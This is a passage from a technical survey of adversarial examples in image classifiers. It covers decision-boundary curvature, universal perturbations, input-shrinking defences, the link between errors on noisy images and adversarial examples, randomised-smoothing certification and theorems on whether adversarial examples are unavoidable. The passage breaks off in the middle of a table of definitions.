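The proof draws a random vector from the subspace. In high dimensions, such a vector is nearly perpendicular to any given image's shortest route to the boundary, so it moves almost every image sideways. The bend then brings the boundary close enough to cross. In the experiment, which matched the proof, the team built the subspace from 100 CIFAR-10 images and drew random vectors from it that were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to change most images' labels. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the purpose-built algorithm did. The paper concludes that a robust classifier must suppress this subspace.

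The curvature values in these early papers may be unreliable. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) tested the formulas on spheres, where the curvature is 1 divided by the radius in every direction. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, the right answer is 0.1, but the formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 paper was wrong by 150,000 on average. An earlier formula, which differs only in scaling the gradient to length 1, was wrong by 0.01, which is the average error when nine of the ten values are right and the tenth is an extra zero. The large error seems to come from a missing scaling step, which would affect the published measurements only if the code omitted it too. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier calculations may have been right for the cases they covered. The fooling rates do not depend on the formula, because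 they were measured by adding patterns to images and counting how many labels changed.

### What a single direction does to a class score

Jetley and colleagues asked what networks use the curved directions for. They analysed one class at a time, such as "frog". They used DeepFool to move every image that the network assigned to another class to the boundary with "frog". At that point, they subtracted the score of the image's original class from the frog score and computed the Hessian of this difference, which is the table of all its second derivatives. The second derivatives describe how the slope of the score difference changes as the image changes. They then averaged the Hessians over all the images and found the eigenvectors of the average, which are perpendicular directions in image space, each with a number called its eigenvalue.

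Moving a distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds about λs²/2 to the score difference, in addition to any linear change. If λ is large and positive, a long enough step in either direction along the eigenvector moves the image towards "frog", and if λ is large and negative, it moves the image away from "frog". If λ is near zero, the score difference barely curves along the eigenvector.

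For CIFAR-10 the full table would have more than nine million entries, so Jetley and colleagues estimate its effect from how the gradient changes over small steps, without writing the table out. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its exact curvature is zero or undefined, but a finite step still captures the overall bend across several pieces.

In the frog example, one of the directions looks like a pattern of diamond stripes. A deer with mild stripes added becomes a "frog", and so does almost any other starting image. Another direction turns frogs into something else. When Jetley and colleagues plotted the frog score against the distance moved, with one curve for each image, the curves had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score is therefore roughly a sum,

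frog score ≈ G(amount of the pattern) + H(everything else in the image)

where G and H are two separate functions. If this were exact, a given change in the amount of striping would have the same effect on the frog score whether the picture showed a deer, a truck or a ship.

This explains why universal perturbations exist. It also explains why, in the 2016 experiments, they moved most images into a few "dominant" labels, although the algorithm did not target any particular label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. In Jetley and colleagues' account, the directions are associated with particular classes, so a pattern built from a few of them pushes images towards those classes.

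The curves were also nearly symmetrical, so subtracting the stripes worked about as well as adding them. Jetley and colleagues suggest that natural images teach networks to ignore the sign of a contrast, since a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. MNIST digits always have contrast of the same sign, and networks trained on them do not necessarily show this symmetry. Along the flat directions, the class scores barely changed over a wide range of movement.

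### Classifying with only a few directions

If networks rely on the curved directions to recognise objects, they should still classify images correctly when only the components along those directions remain. Jetley and colleagues tested this by projecting images onto subspaces spanned by different sets of directions. For each class, they used the most positively curved directions, the most negatively curved, both together, or the flattest, and measured accuracy as they added directions. In many cases a fairly small number of curved directions determined most of the network's decisions, and the sign of the curvature made essentially no difference. The flattest directions were far less useful for classification.

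They then measured how much of various attacks lay in the same subspaces. For DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and universal perturbations, the share was high in subspaces that were useful for classification and low in the others. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that a class score depends on most, showed the same pattern.

A simpler version of the test is more convincing because it takes its directions from attacks alone, without using Hessians. Jetley and colleagues stacked DeepFool perturbations for many images into a matrix and extracted its leading directions. When they projected clean images onto these directions, accuracy rose quickly as they added more, much as it had with the most curved directions, but it rose slowly when they started from the least important attack directions. The method also needs little enough computation to run on ImageNet networks.

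Finally, Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to one subspace at a time and had it find the shortest perturbation there. It needed large perturbations in subspaces that the network hardly used and small ones in subspaces that captured the object's appearance. An attacker who avoids the classification directions therefore needs a larger perturbation. People could also recognise images projected onto the subspaces where small perturbations worked. Jetley and colleagues take this to mean that the features themselves are sound and that the problem is how the network responds to them.

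Some overlap between classification and attack is unavoidable, because both can use only directions that affect the network's scores. It took experiments to show that so few directions are enough, that they are the same for most images, and that small movements along them outweigh everything else in the picture.

The projection test also helps assess whether adversarial examples come from overfitting. Tanay and Griffin had proposed an explanation of this kind in 2016. An overfitted network learns patterns in its training images that do not hold for new ones, so it is more accurate on training images than on test images. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the most vulnerable directions, the two accuracies were almost identical, and a gap appeared only as less important directions were added back. The vulnerable directions therefore carry information that helps classify new images from the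 same source, even though people do not use it in the same way. Later researchers call such patterns non-robust features.

### Shrinking images as a defence

If attacks need particular directions, an obvious defence is to delete those directions. Several groups had proposed compressing each image before classifying it, and Gao and colleagues had removed the network's internal features that changed most under attack. Jetley and colleagues predicted that every such defence would lower accuracy and leave the network open to attack along the directions it still used.

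They tested the prediction with AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet images. Before classification, they shrank each image and then enlarged it to the 227 by 227 pixels that AlexNet takes, which blurred out fine detail. They attacked the system with this blurring step using DeepFool perturbations computed for the original network, first at their original length and then at up to ten times that length. The fooling rate is the share of labels that changed.

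| Side after shrinking (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, original length | 2 times longer | 5 times longer | 10 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 82.95% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

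At 200 pixels, the defence stops two-thirds of the attacks and lowers accuracy by about two points. But the original attacks were so small that an attacker can easily use longer ones. An attack ten times as long is still only about 2% of the length of the image. Random noise of that length would not do the same damage. In CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, noise nearly four times as long changed only 10% of the labels.

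The longer perturbations were still designed for the original network. For sizes of 100 and 120 pixels, Jetley and colleagues also attacked the blurred system directly by restricting DeepFool to the directions that remain after the shrinking. This attack was as effective as DeepFool had been against the original network. The apparent gain in robustness therefore came largely from testing the defence with an attack not designed for it.

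Puzzlingly, stronger shrinking makes the attack in the table more successful at the original length, even though it removes more of the perturbation. Perhaps the blurring itself changes some labels, which would count as successes for the attack.

### Can a retrained network do without these directions?

The claim that suppressing the vulnerable directions reduces accuracy is well supported for a fixed network, whose later layers were trained to use the information that suppression removes. Jetley and colleagues did not test a network trained without that information.

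Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, separated the two cases with an experiment using the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad (low-frequency) to fine (high-frequency). An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had nearby decision boundaries in both ranges. The team then kept only the lower half of the frequencies along each side of the images. The ordinary network classified 27.45% of these filtered images correctly. A network trained on filtered images from the start scored 89.67%, and its accuracy on the original test images was about three points below the ordinary network's. It was also insensitive to high-frequency perturbations.

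Retraining therefore recovers most of the accuracy that a fixed network loses when directions are removed from its input. The retrained network was still about three points less accurate, so the experiment does not refute the claim that suppressing directions reduces accuracy. The network also still had nearby decision boundaries at low frequencies, so the experiment does not show that it was robust overall. This result does not contradict Jetley and colleagues' other prediction, that a network stays vulnerable along whatever directions it still uses.

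Other experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues help explain why the directions coincide. They trained a deep network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, in which one direction determined the label and the other 99 contained only noise. The typical distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction, but 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. The network's classification therefore depended mainly on the direction that separated the classes and very little on the others.

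ImageNet networks are easiest to fool with low-frequency perturbations. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every ImageNet image and trained new networks on the result. The range of frequencies where the networks were most vulnerable largely moved with the swapped information, though not as an exact mirror image. The architecture and training method stayed the same, so which frequencies a network is vulnerable to depends heavily on the data.

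In another artificial dataset, however, the network could use either of two directions, each of which determined the label completely. Along the first, the two classes lay at distance ε on either side of zero. Along the second, they alternated every 10 units, so boundaries halfway between neighbouring groups would be at least 5 units from every point. When ε was below 0.2, the network relied almost entirely on the second direction. Once ε passed 0.5, it abruptly switched to the first. It classified every test point correctly in both cases, but after the switch, a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.5 could change its prediction. Boundaries across the second direction would have given the same accuracy and withstood perturbations almost ten times as long.

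This is a counterexample to the idea that a network must rely on vulnerable directions to be accurate. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suspect that training favours solutions in which points of the same class can be joined by a straight path, which the alternating pattern does not allow. Real images may have fewer equally good alternatives to the vulnerable directions, so the example does not show how much accuracy a robust image classifier would have to give up.

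How a network is retrained also matters. In the 2016 experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network for five more rounds on images with universal perturbations added. New universal perturbations then fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%, but repeating the procedure raised the rate to 80.0%. The likely reason, according to their 2017 analysis, is that the shared subspace contains many different universal perturbations, so training against ten of them leaves the others effective.

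Adversarial training, which constantly updates its perturbations, has a larger effect. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that it greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around images. Penalising this curvature directly during training made the network about as robust as adversarial training did, which suggests that the lower curvature contributes to the robustness. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks ignore high-frequency features that ordinary networks rely on, even though the training perturbations are mostly low-frequency. Retraining can therefore change which directions a network uses, although it usually reduces clean accuracy.

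Jetley and colleagues limit their claim to how networks use features "as it stands", and say that a real solution needs "a fundamentally more insightful (and likely complicated) use of features". For example, a network might count stripes as evidence of a frog only when they appear on something shaped like a frog. The frog score would then no longer be a sum of separate contributions.

### Later tests and newer networks

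Two later papers disagree about what universal perturbations contain. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) supports much of Jetley and colleagues' account. It finds that universal perturbations act on the network like features of a class, so strongly that the image they are added to behaves like noise, whereas perturbations made for a single image behave more like noise than like features. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, report that universal perturbations contain much less information useful for classifying new images than ordinary adversarial perturbations do.

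The two findings are compatible if a pattern can control a network's output without reliably indicating the class in real photographs. That would weaken the part of Jetley and colleagues' argument based on universal perturbations. It would matter less for their projection test, in which directions taken from ordinary DeepFool perturbations were enough to classify clean test images.

Paiton and colleagues made the most recent measurements of the boundary itself, using two much larger CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16. For each of 100 test images, they found the direction in which the boundary is closest, then the closest direction perpendicular to that one, and so on for at least 50 directions. The boundary was close in all of these directions. A perturbation of L2 length 0.25 along the first direction cut the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%, and one of the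 same length along the tenth cut it to 10.48%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 90.83% on clean images and 79.93% when they were perturbed along its first direction.

The boundary was more curved in these directions than in random ones, and adversarial training made it flatter, which agrees with the earlier work. Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did, which again suggests that a network's accuracy does not determine the shape of its boundary. But they searched for new directions around each image, so they confirmed the link between curvature and vulnerability without testing whether different images share the same directions.

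Evidence from other kinds of model is more indirect. *T-VSS* (2026) examines a vision-language model, which relates images to text, and compares its internal features for 64 differently cropped or altered views of each ImageNet picture. A few directions contain 90% of the variation between views, and the variation is more concentrated when the pictures have been attacked. But these are directions in the model's internal features rather than in pixels, and they describe how views differ rather than how the model tells classes apart.

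*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a different explanation for vision transformers, whereas Jetley and colleagues studied convolutional networks. When a layer has to represent more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, so changing one also changes others. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. Across attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual score changes reached 0.89. The correlation weakened as the layer became wide enough to give each class its own dimension, so the directions an attack takes depend partly on the width of the network, even when the data stay the same.

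## Do mistakes on noisy images predict adversarial examples?

The argument about spheres relies on a known distribution, but the distribution of photographs is unknown. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues therefore applied the argument to noisy copies of a single photograph, whose distribution has an exact formula. They made each copy by adding Gaussian noise, an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ, to every colour value. They assumed that every copy keeps the photograph's true label.

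Corruption robustness is accuracy on images altered by chance, such as by noise, blur or fog. Researchers had mostly studied it separately from adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues argue that the two are the same problem, and that a network's mistakes on noisy images already imply that the adversarial examples found by attacks exist.

### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the photograph, and that the classifier gets everything beyond it wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a noisy copy across. However many dimensions the image has, that part is a single normal number with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when it exceeds d, so the error rate in noise is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below t. Solving for the distance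 gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues work through an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so for a linear classifier the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, n, but the distance to the noisy copies does, and is about σ√n. In three dimensions the copies would be 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 they are 5.54 away, or 24 times as far as the nearest error. A linear classifier that fails on 1% of these heavily disturbed images must therefore also fail on an image that looks the same as the original.

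Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already found the factor of √n in *Robustness of classifiers*. They proved that, for a linear classifier, the distance an image has to move in a random direction before its label changes is of the order of √n times the shortest distance to the boundary. They also considered an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor is then √(n/m), so an attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does.

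Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same relation holds for curved boundaries, up to constant factors, if the curvature is small enough. They tested it on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. When m was 1% of n, the average perturbation was only 4% to 10% longer than √(n/m) predicts. This fits the later finding that the boundary near an image is almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few, since most directions in a random subspace are then almost flat.

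### How well the flat picture fits real networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks (one with standard training, one trained on noisy images and one adversarially trained) and on two ImageNet networks (one with standard training and one trained on noisy images). For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong. They then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level.

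Most of the measurements fell close to that line. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than its performance in noise predicted. The plotted points are medians over groups of 50 images, which hides exceptions, and the search stopped at a distance of 1. Still, the formula has no free parameters, so the agreement is good evidence that the errors in noise and the adversarial examples belong to the same large region.

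Two-dimensional slices through the input space show this region directly. Each slice passes through a clean image, an error found by adding random noise and an error found by PGD. In the examples Ford and colleagues feature, both errors lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. The adversarial example differs from the other points in the region only in that it is closer to the clean image.

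The distances in individual slices match less closely. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" is 0.246 away, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. If the boundary with that class were flat, the network would misclassify 38% of the noisy copies, so either it labelled many of them "indri" or the boundary is far from flat at this scale.

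For one CIFAR-10 image, the nearest point classified as "frog" was 0.159 away, compared with a published prediction of 0.081. That prediction seems to be a mistake, because it corresponds to an error rate of 2.1% at the noise level used, not the stated 0.21%. The formula gives 0.115 for the stated rate, closer to the measured distance. Other slices look messier, and in some the random error and the adversarial error belong to different classes.

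Ford and colleagues also connected the two kinds of error more directly by averaging many misclassified noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image. The network misclassified about 1.7% of this image's noisy copies at σ = 0.05. Averaging cancels the noise that the copies do not share. The network still misclassified the average, although it was only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for each copy. The random errors therefore share an adversarial component, and the rest of their noise has little effect on the label. The nearest error PGD found for this image was 0.12 away, and the formula gives 0.11.

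### A theorem about noisy images

There is also a strict result that needs no flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell published in 1975, plays the role here that the inequality for caps played on the sphere. Among all error sets that contain a given share μ of the noisy copies, it identifies the half-space as the one with the fewest noisy copies near it. For any classifier, the share of noisy copies within a distance ε of an error is therefore at least

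Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

Let ε be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. Half the copies are within this distance, so the expression above is at most ½. Φ reaches ½ at zero, so Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ is at most zero, and the median distance ε is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is the same formula as before, but it is now an upper limit for every classifier.

However, the limit applies to distances from the *noisy* copies, and most attacks start from the clean image. The theorem does not limit the clean image's distance from an error, because the clean image is at the centre of the noise, where noisy copies almost never fall. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond that. In noise of σ = 0.1, about 1% of the copies would land outside this ball, and a typical copy would be only about 0.16 from an error, which is within the theorem's limit.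 But the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as the flat formula predicts. No real network behaves like this, but only measurement can establish that, so for clean images the link between errors in noise and adversarial examples is an empirical fit.

To compare real networks with the limit, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD for 200 steps from each copy. All five networks came close to the limit. Rearranging a network's errors can therefore do little to make noisy images safer, and a large gain requires fewer errors in noise. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had improved robustness around noisy images mainly by reducing errors in noise. This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images, since accuracy in noise can rise while clean accuracy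 falls.

For a typical noisy image to be more than 5 away from the nearest error in noise of σ = 0.6, the error rate has to be below 10⁻¹⁵. Networks trained on noisy images do not come close to this. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For about 40% of the test images, another network trained and tested at σ = 0.1 misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies. By the theorem, a typical noisy copy of any of those images is within 0.31 of an error.

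### Noise as a test of defences

Noise is much easier to apply than a strong attack, so Ford and colleagues propose it as a check on new defences. They tried it on several published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, removing noise before classification, and randomly resizing and padding the image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already shown that these methods left the nearby errors in place and only disrupted the gradients that attacks such as PGD use to find them. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on noisy images did, so their inventors could have spotted the problem early with a simple noise test.

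Passing the test proves much less. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) shows that a classifier can withstand large random perturbations and still fail under small deliberate ones, and that the number of random samples needed to find the weakness can grow exponentially with the dimension. The flat formula makes this plausible, since only about one noisy copy in 10²³ crosses a boundary that is 1 away when σ is 0.1. Ford and colleagues could use noise to predict distances because they raised the noise until 1% of the copies failed.

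### Where the link breaks down

If adversarial and corruption robustness were the same problem, training for either should improve both. Ford and colleagues tested this on a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, show that this is true in some cases but not others.

| Training | Average over corruptions | Shot noise | Pixelation | Most severe loss of contrast | Most severe fog |
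|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3 | 59.3 | 74.0 | 85.7 | 76.6 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 19.4 | 38.0 |
| Noise, σ = 0.4 | 74.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 18.0 | 24.0 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light) by more than 23 points, although the network was never trained on such images. But it lowered accuracy on images with severely reduced contrast by 30 points, and training on noise lowered that accuracy even more. People can easily recognise a truck in a low-contrast picture, so this is a serious failure, and it doesn't show in the average over all corruptions.

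*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) suggests a reason. Photographs have most of their content in low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy. This helps against noise and blur, which mainly affect fine detail. Fog and contrast changes affect the low frequencies, which a network must use to classify images. The paper tested whether training on images with added random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog would fix this. The resulting network was more robust to low-frequency perturbations, but its accuracy on foggy images fell. Robustness to one kind of random change therefore may not carry over even to a closely matched one.

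Even small changes to the noise can greatly affect accuracy. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate under the most severe Gaussian noise when Ford and colleagues added the noise directly. It was 10% accurate on the benchmark's published files, which contain the same corruption after JPEG compression, although the difference between the images is hard for people to see.

On MNIST, even the link between adversarial robustness and Gaussian noise fails. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resists small L∞ perturbations far better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When random pixels were turned black or white, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. It did better only when the digits were randomly warped, with 93.2% accuracy to the ordinary network's 89.5%.

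The cause appears to be a threshold that the network applies to each pixel. In black-and-white images, this restores nearly black and nearly white values to what they were. An ideal threshold at 0.5 would undo every perturbation that changes each pixel by less than 0.5. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no such limit and would push about 5% of the pixels, or nearly 40 in each digit, across the threshold. Thresholding makes the classifier far from linear, so the flat formula no longer applies. The noise test can therefore wrongly fail a defence that resists the attack it was built for.

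### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Ford and colleagues used errors on noisy images to predict where a given network fails. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier whose accuracy on noisy images guarantees a degree of robustness. Its method, randomised smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed earlier, runs any base classifier on many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most frequent prediction. Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how far an attacker can move the image without changing that output.

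Suppose the base classifier assigns a share p of the noisy copies to the winning class, with p above one half. An attacker then shifts the image, along with its noisy copies, by a perturbation δ. If we know nothing else about the base classifier, we have to assume that the copies it assigns to other classes, a share of 1 − p, lie where the shift raises the probability by the largest factor. This factor grows with distance in the direction of δ, so in the worst case the other classes occupy everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

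For this boundary to cut off a share of 1 − p, it has to be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. The shift brings the image closer to it by the length of δ, so the winning class now gets a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as the perturbation is shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified radius R equals the distance in Ford and colleagues' formula, because Φ⁻¹(p) = −Φ⁻¹(1 − p). If the base classifier is 99% accurate on the noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.23. But the two results concern different classifiers. The isoperimetric inequality sets an upper limit on how far typical noisy copies can be from the base classifier's errors, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem sets a lower limit on how far an attacker must move the image to change the smoothed classifier's answer. The base classifier may still have errors much closer than R, but they are too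 few to change the vote.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. This limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, even when all 100,000 copies get the same label. The sampling is also slow, at 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the hardware of the time. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, and instead trains a second network to predict the votes.

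A larger σ allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at radius 3 with σ = 1. Accuracy on clean images was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. The radii are tiny compared with the noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise in a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 97, so a network has to cope with random changes of that size to be certified against deliberate changes of length 0.5.

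Later work has mostly improved the base classifier's accuracy in noise. The leading approach cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classifying it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) also trained the classifier on the cleaned copies that confused it most. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at radius 1 and 29% at radius 3. They tested only 100 images, so these figures could easily be several points off.

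Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, used 500 images and a single network that handles noisy images without a separate cleaning step. The network reached 64.0% at radius 0.5 and 51.2% at radius 1, and took 1 minute 41 seconds per image. Diffusion-based methods were still ahead on ImageNet in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), but the one timed there took almost 26 minutes per image, compared with three minutes for plain smoothing.

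On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of images at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1. These figures are lower than the 75.28% robust accuracy of the best network in Bunzel's survey, but that figure is for L∞ perturbations and is only an upper bound. Barring a small chance of sampling error, no attack can lower a certified accuracy.

Networks that limit how fast their scores can change avoid the sampling. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built one in which the output can never move farther than the input does, so the top score's lead over the second-highest gives a guaranteed radius. With two billion weights, it certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1 and classifies 41.0% of clean images correctly. Its guarantee is certain rather than 99.9% probable, but at this radius it covers less than half as many images as the best smoothed classifiers.

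## Are adversarial examples unavoidable for every classifier?

The limit on robustness for the concentric spheres comes from concentration of measure, which also occurs in many other distributions. In 2018, several groups used it to prove that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples on much broader kinds of data. Later work casts doubt on whether photographs belong to those kinds.

### From spheres to any concentrated distribution

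Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, replaced the sphere with an arbitrary distribution and distance measure. They describe the distribution by its concentration function, α(b), which is the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of the probability. In a concentrated distribution, α(b) is close to zero even for small b.

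If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. To prove this, suppose instead that at least half of the inputs are farther than b from every error. Enlarging this set by b leaves out at most α(b) of the probability. Since the error rate is greater than α(b), the enlarged set must contain an error. Some input in the original set is therefore within b of an error, which contradicts the assumption. Because more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error, all but at most α(b₂) of the inputs lie within b + b₂ of one.

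For many distributions in n dimensions, α(b) is at most k₁exp(−k₂b²n), where k₁ and k₂ are constants. These include the Gaussian distribution and the uniform distributions on the sphere and the cube, all suitably scaled. If typical inputs have a length of about 1, a perturbation of the order of 1/√n is then enough to reach an error from most of them. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives figures for strings of n random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the strings, an attacker can reach an error from half of them by changing about 1.17√n bits, and from 99% by changing 2.34√n bits. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 bits.

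Neither paper claims that photographs are concentrated. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave that question to future work, and Diochnos and colleagues say the bounds proved so far do not cover image distributions.

### Guarantees that need no errors

These results all start from a classifier that makes some mistakes. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a guarantee that also applies to a classifier with no errors. They treat images as points in the unit cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The images of each class have a probability density, and U is its highest value for the class in question. The cube has volume 1, so U is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube and 2 for a class spread evenly over half of it. The theorem covers any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and at most one class can be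 an exception. With a probability of at least

1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

the classifier either gets a random image of that class wrong or gives a different label to some point within an L2 distance ε of it.

The proof starts with the part of the cube that the classifier assigns to other classes, which fills at least half of the volume. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube shows that nearly all of the remaining volume is within ε of that part. Only images in the small volume left over are safe. Since the density of the class is at most U, an image from the class falls there with probability at most U times that volume.

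The published formula appears to have a mistaken factor of 2 in its exponent. The isoperimetric inequality limits the safe volume to at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε), for which the standard estimate is exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Shafahi and colleagues use exp(−πε²) elsewhere in the paper. The published formula also fails for a high-dimensional cube cut in half at right angles to its long diagonal, for example at ε = 1.5. The correction weakens the guarantee somewhat, but the argument still holds.

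With the corrected exponent, if a class evenly fills half of the cube, at least 98.6% of its images are misclassified or within distance 1 of a point that the classifier labels differently. This is a short distance, since two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube of CIFAR-10 are about 22.6 apart. The formula does not include the number of dimensions n, but the cube's diagonal is √n, so a fixed ε becomes smaller relative to the cube as n grows. The unit sphere stays the same size as n grows, and its guarantee includes n explicitly. The guaranteed fraction is 1 − V√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2), where V is the class's highest density relative to a uniform distribution and ε is measured along the surface.

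The cube theorem gives only a weak guarantee at the usual L∞ limits. Consider a classifier that compares one pixel value with ½ and ignores the rest. A perturbation of at most 8/255 per value can change its output only if that pixel value is within 8/255 of ½, which is true of about 6% of the cube. A theorem that covers every way of dividing the cube therefore cannot guarantee adversarial examples for more than about 6% of it at this limit.

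Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a different assumption about the data. They suppose that a generator produces each image from d independent standard normal numbers, called latent variables, as many image-generating networks do. The generator is smooth, meaning that moving the latent variables by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. If no class accounts for more than half of the images, the share of images within η of a change of label is at least

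1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²))

The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the latent variables, then uses the smoothness of the generator to extend the result to images. At η = 2L, the share is at least 83%. If L is 1 and images are typically as long as their latent vectors, about √d for d latent variables, a perturbation of this size is 20% of the image's length for 100 latent variables and 2% for 10,000.

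A classifier gets closest to this limit if its decision boundary is flat in the space of latent variables. Fawzi and colleagues compare this with a boundary that divides the space into a checkerboard of unit cells. With 100 latent variables, a latent step of 0.01 can change the label of at least 63% of inputs on the checkerboard, but of only 0.8% with a flat boundary through the middle. They also prove that two accurate classifiers must share many adversarial perturbations, which may explain why attacks transfer from one network to another.

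### When does a changed label count as an error?

The theorems define adversarial examples in different ways, and under some of these definitions a classifier with no errors can have them. Diochnos and colleagues classify the definitions by what the label of the perturbed input is compared with.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if the classifier's label for the perturbed input differs from | Example of use |
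|---|---|---|
| Error region | the true label of the perturbed input | Mahloujifar and colleagues |
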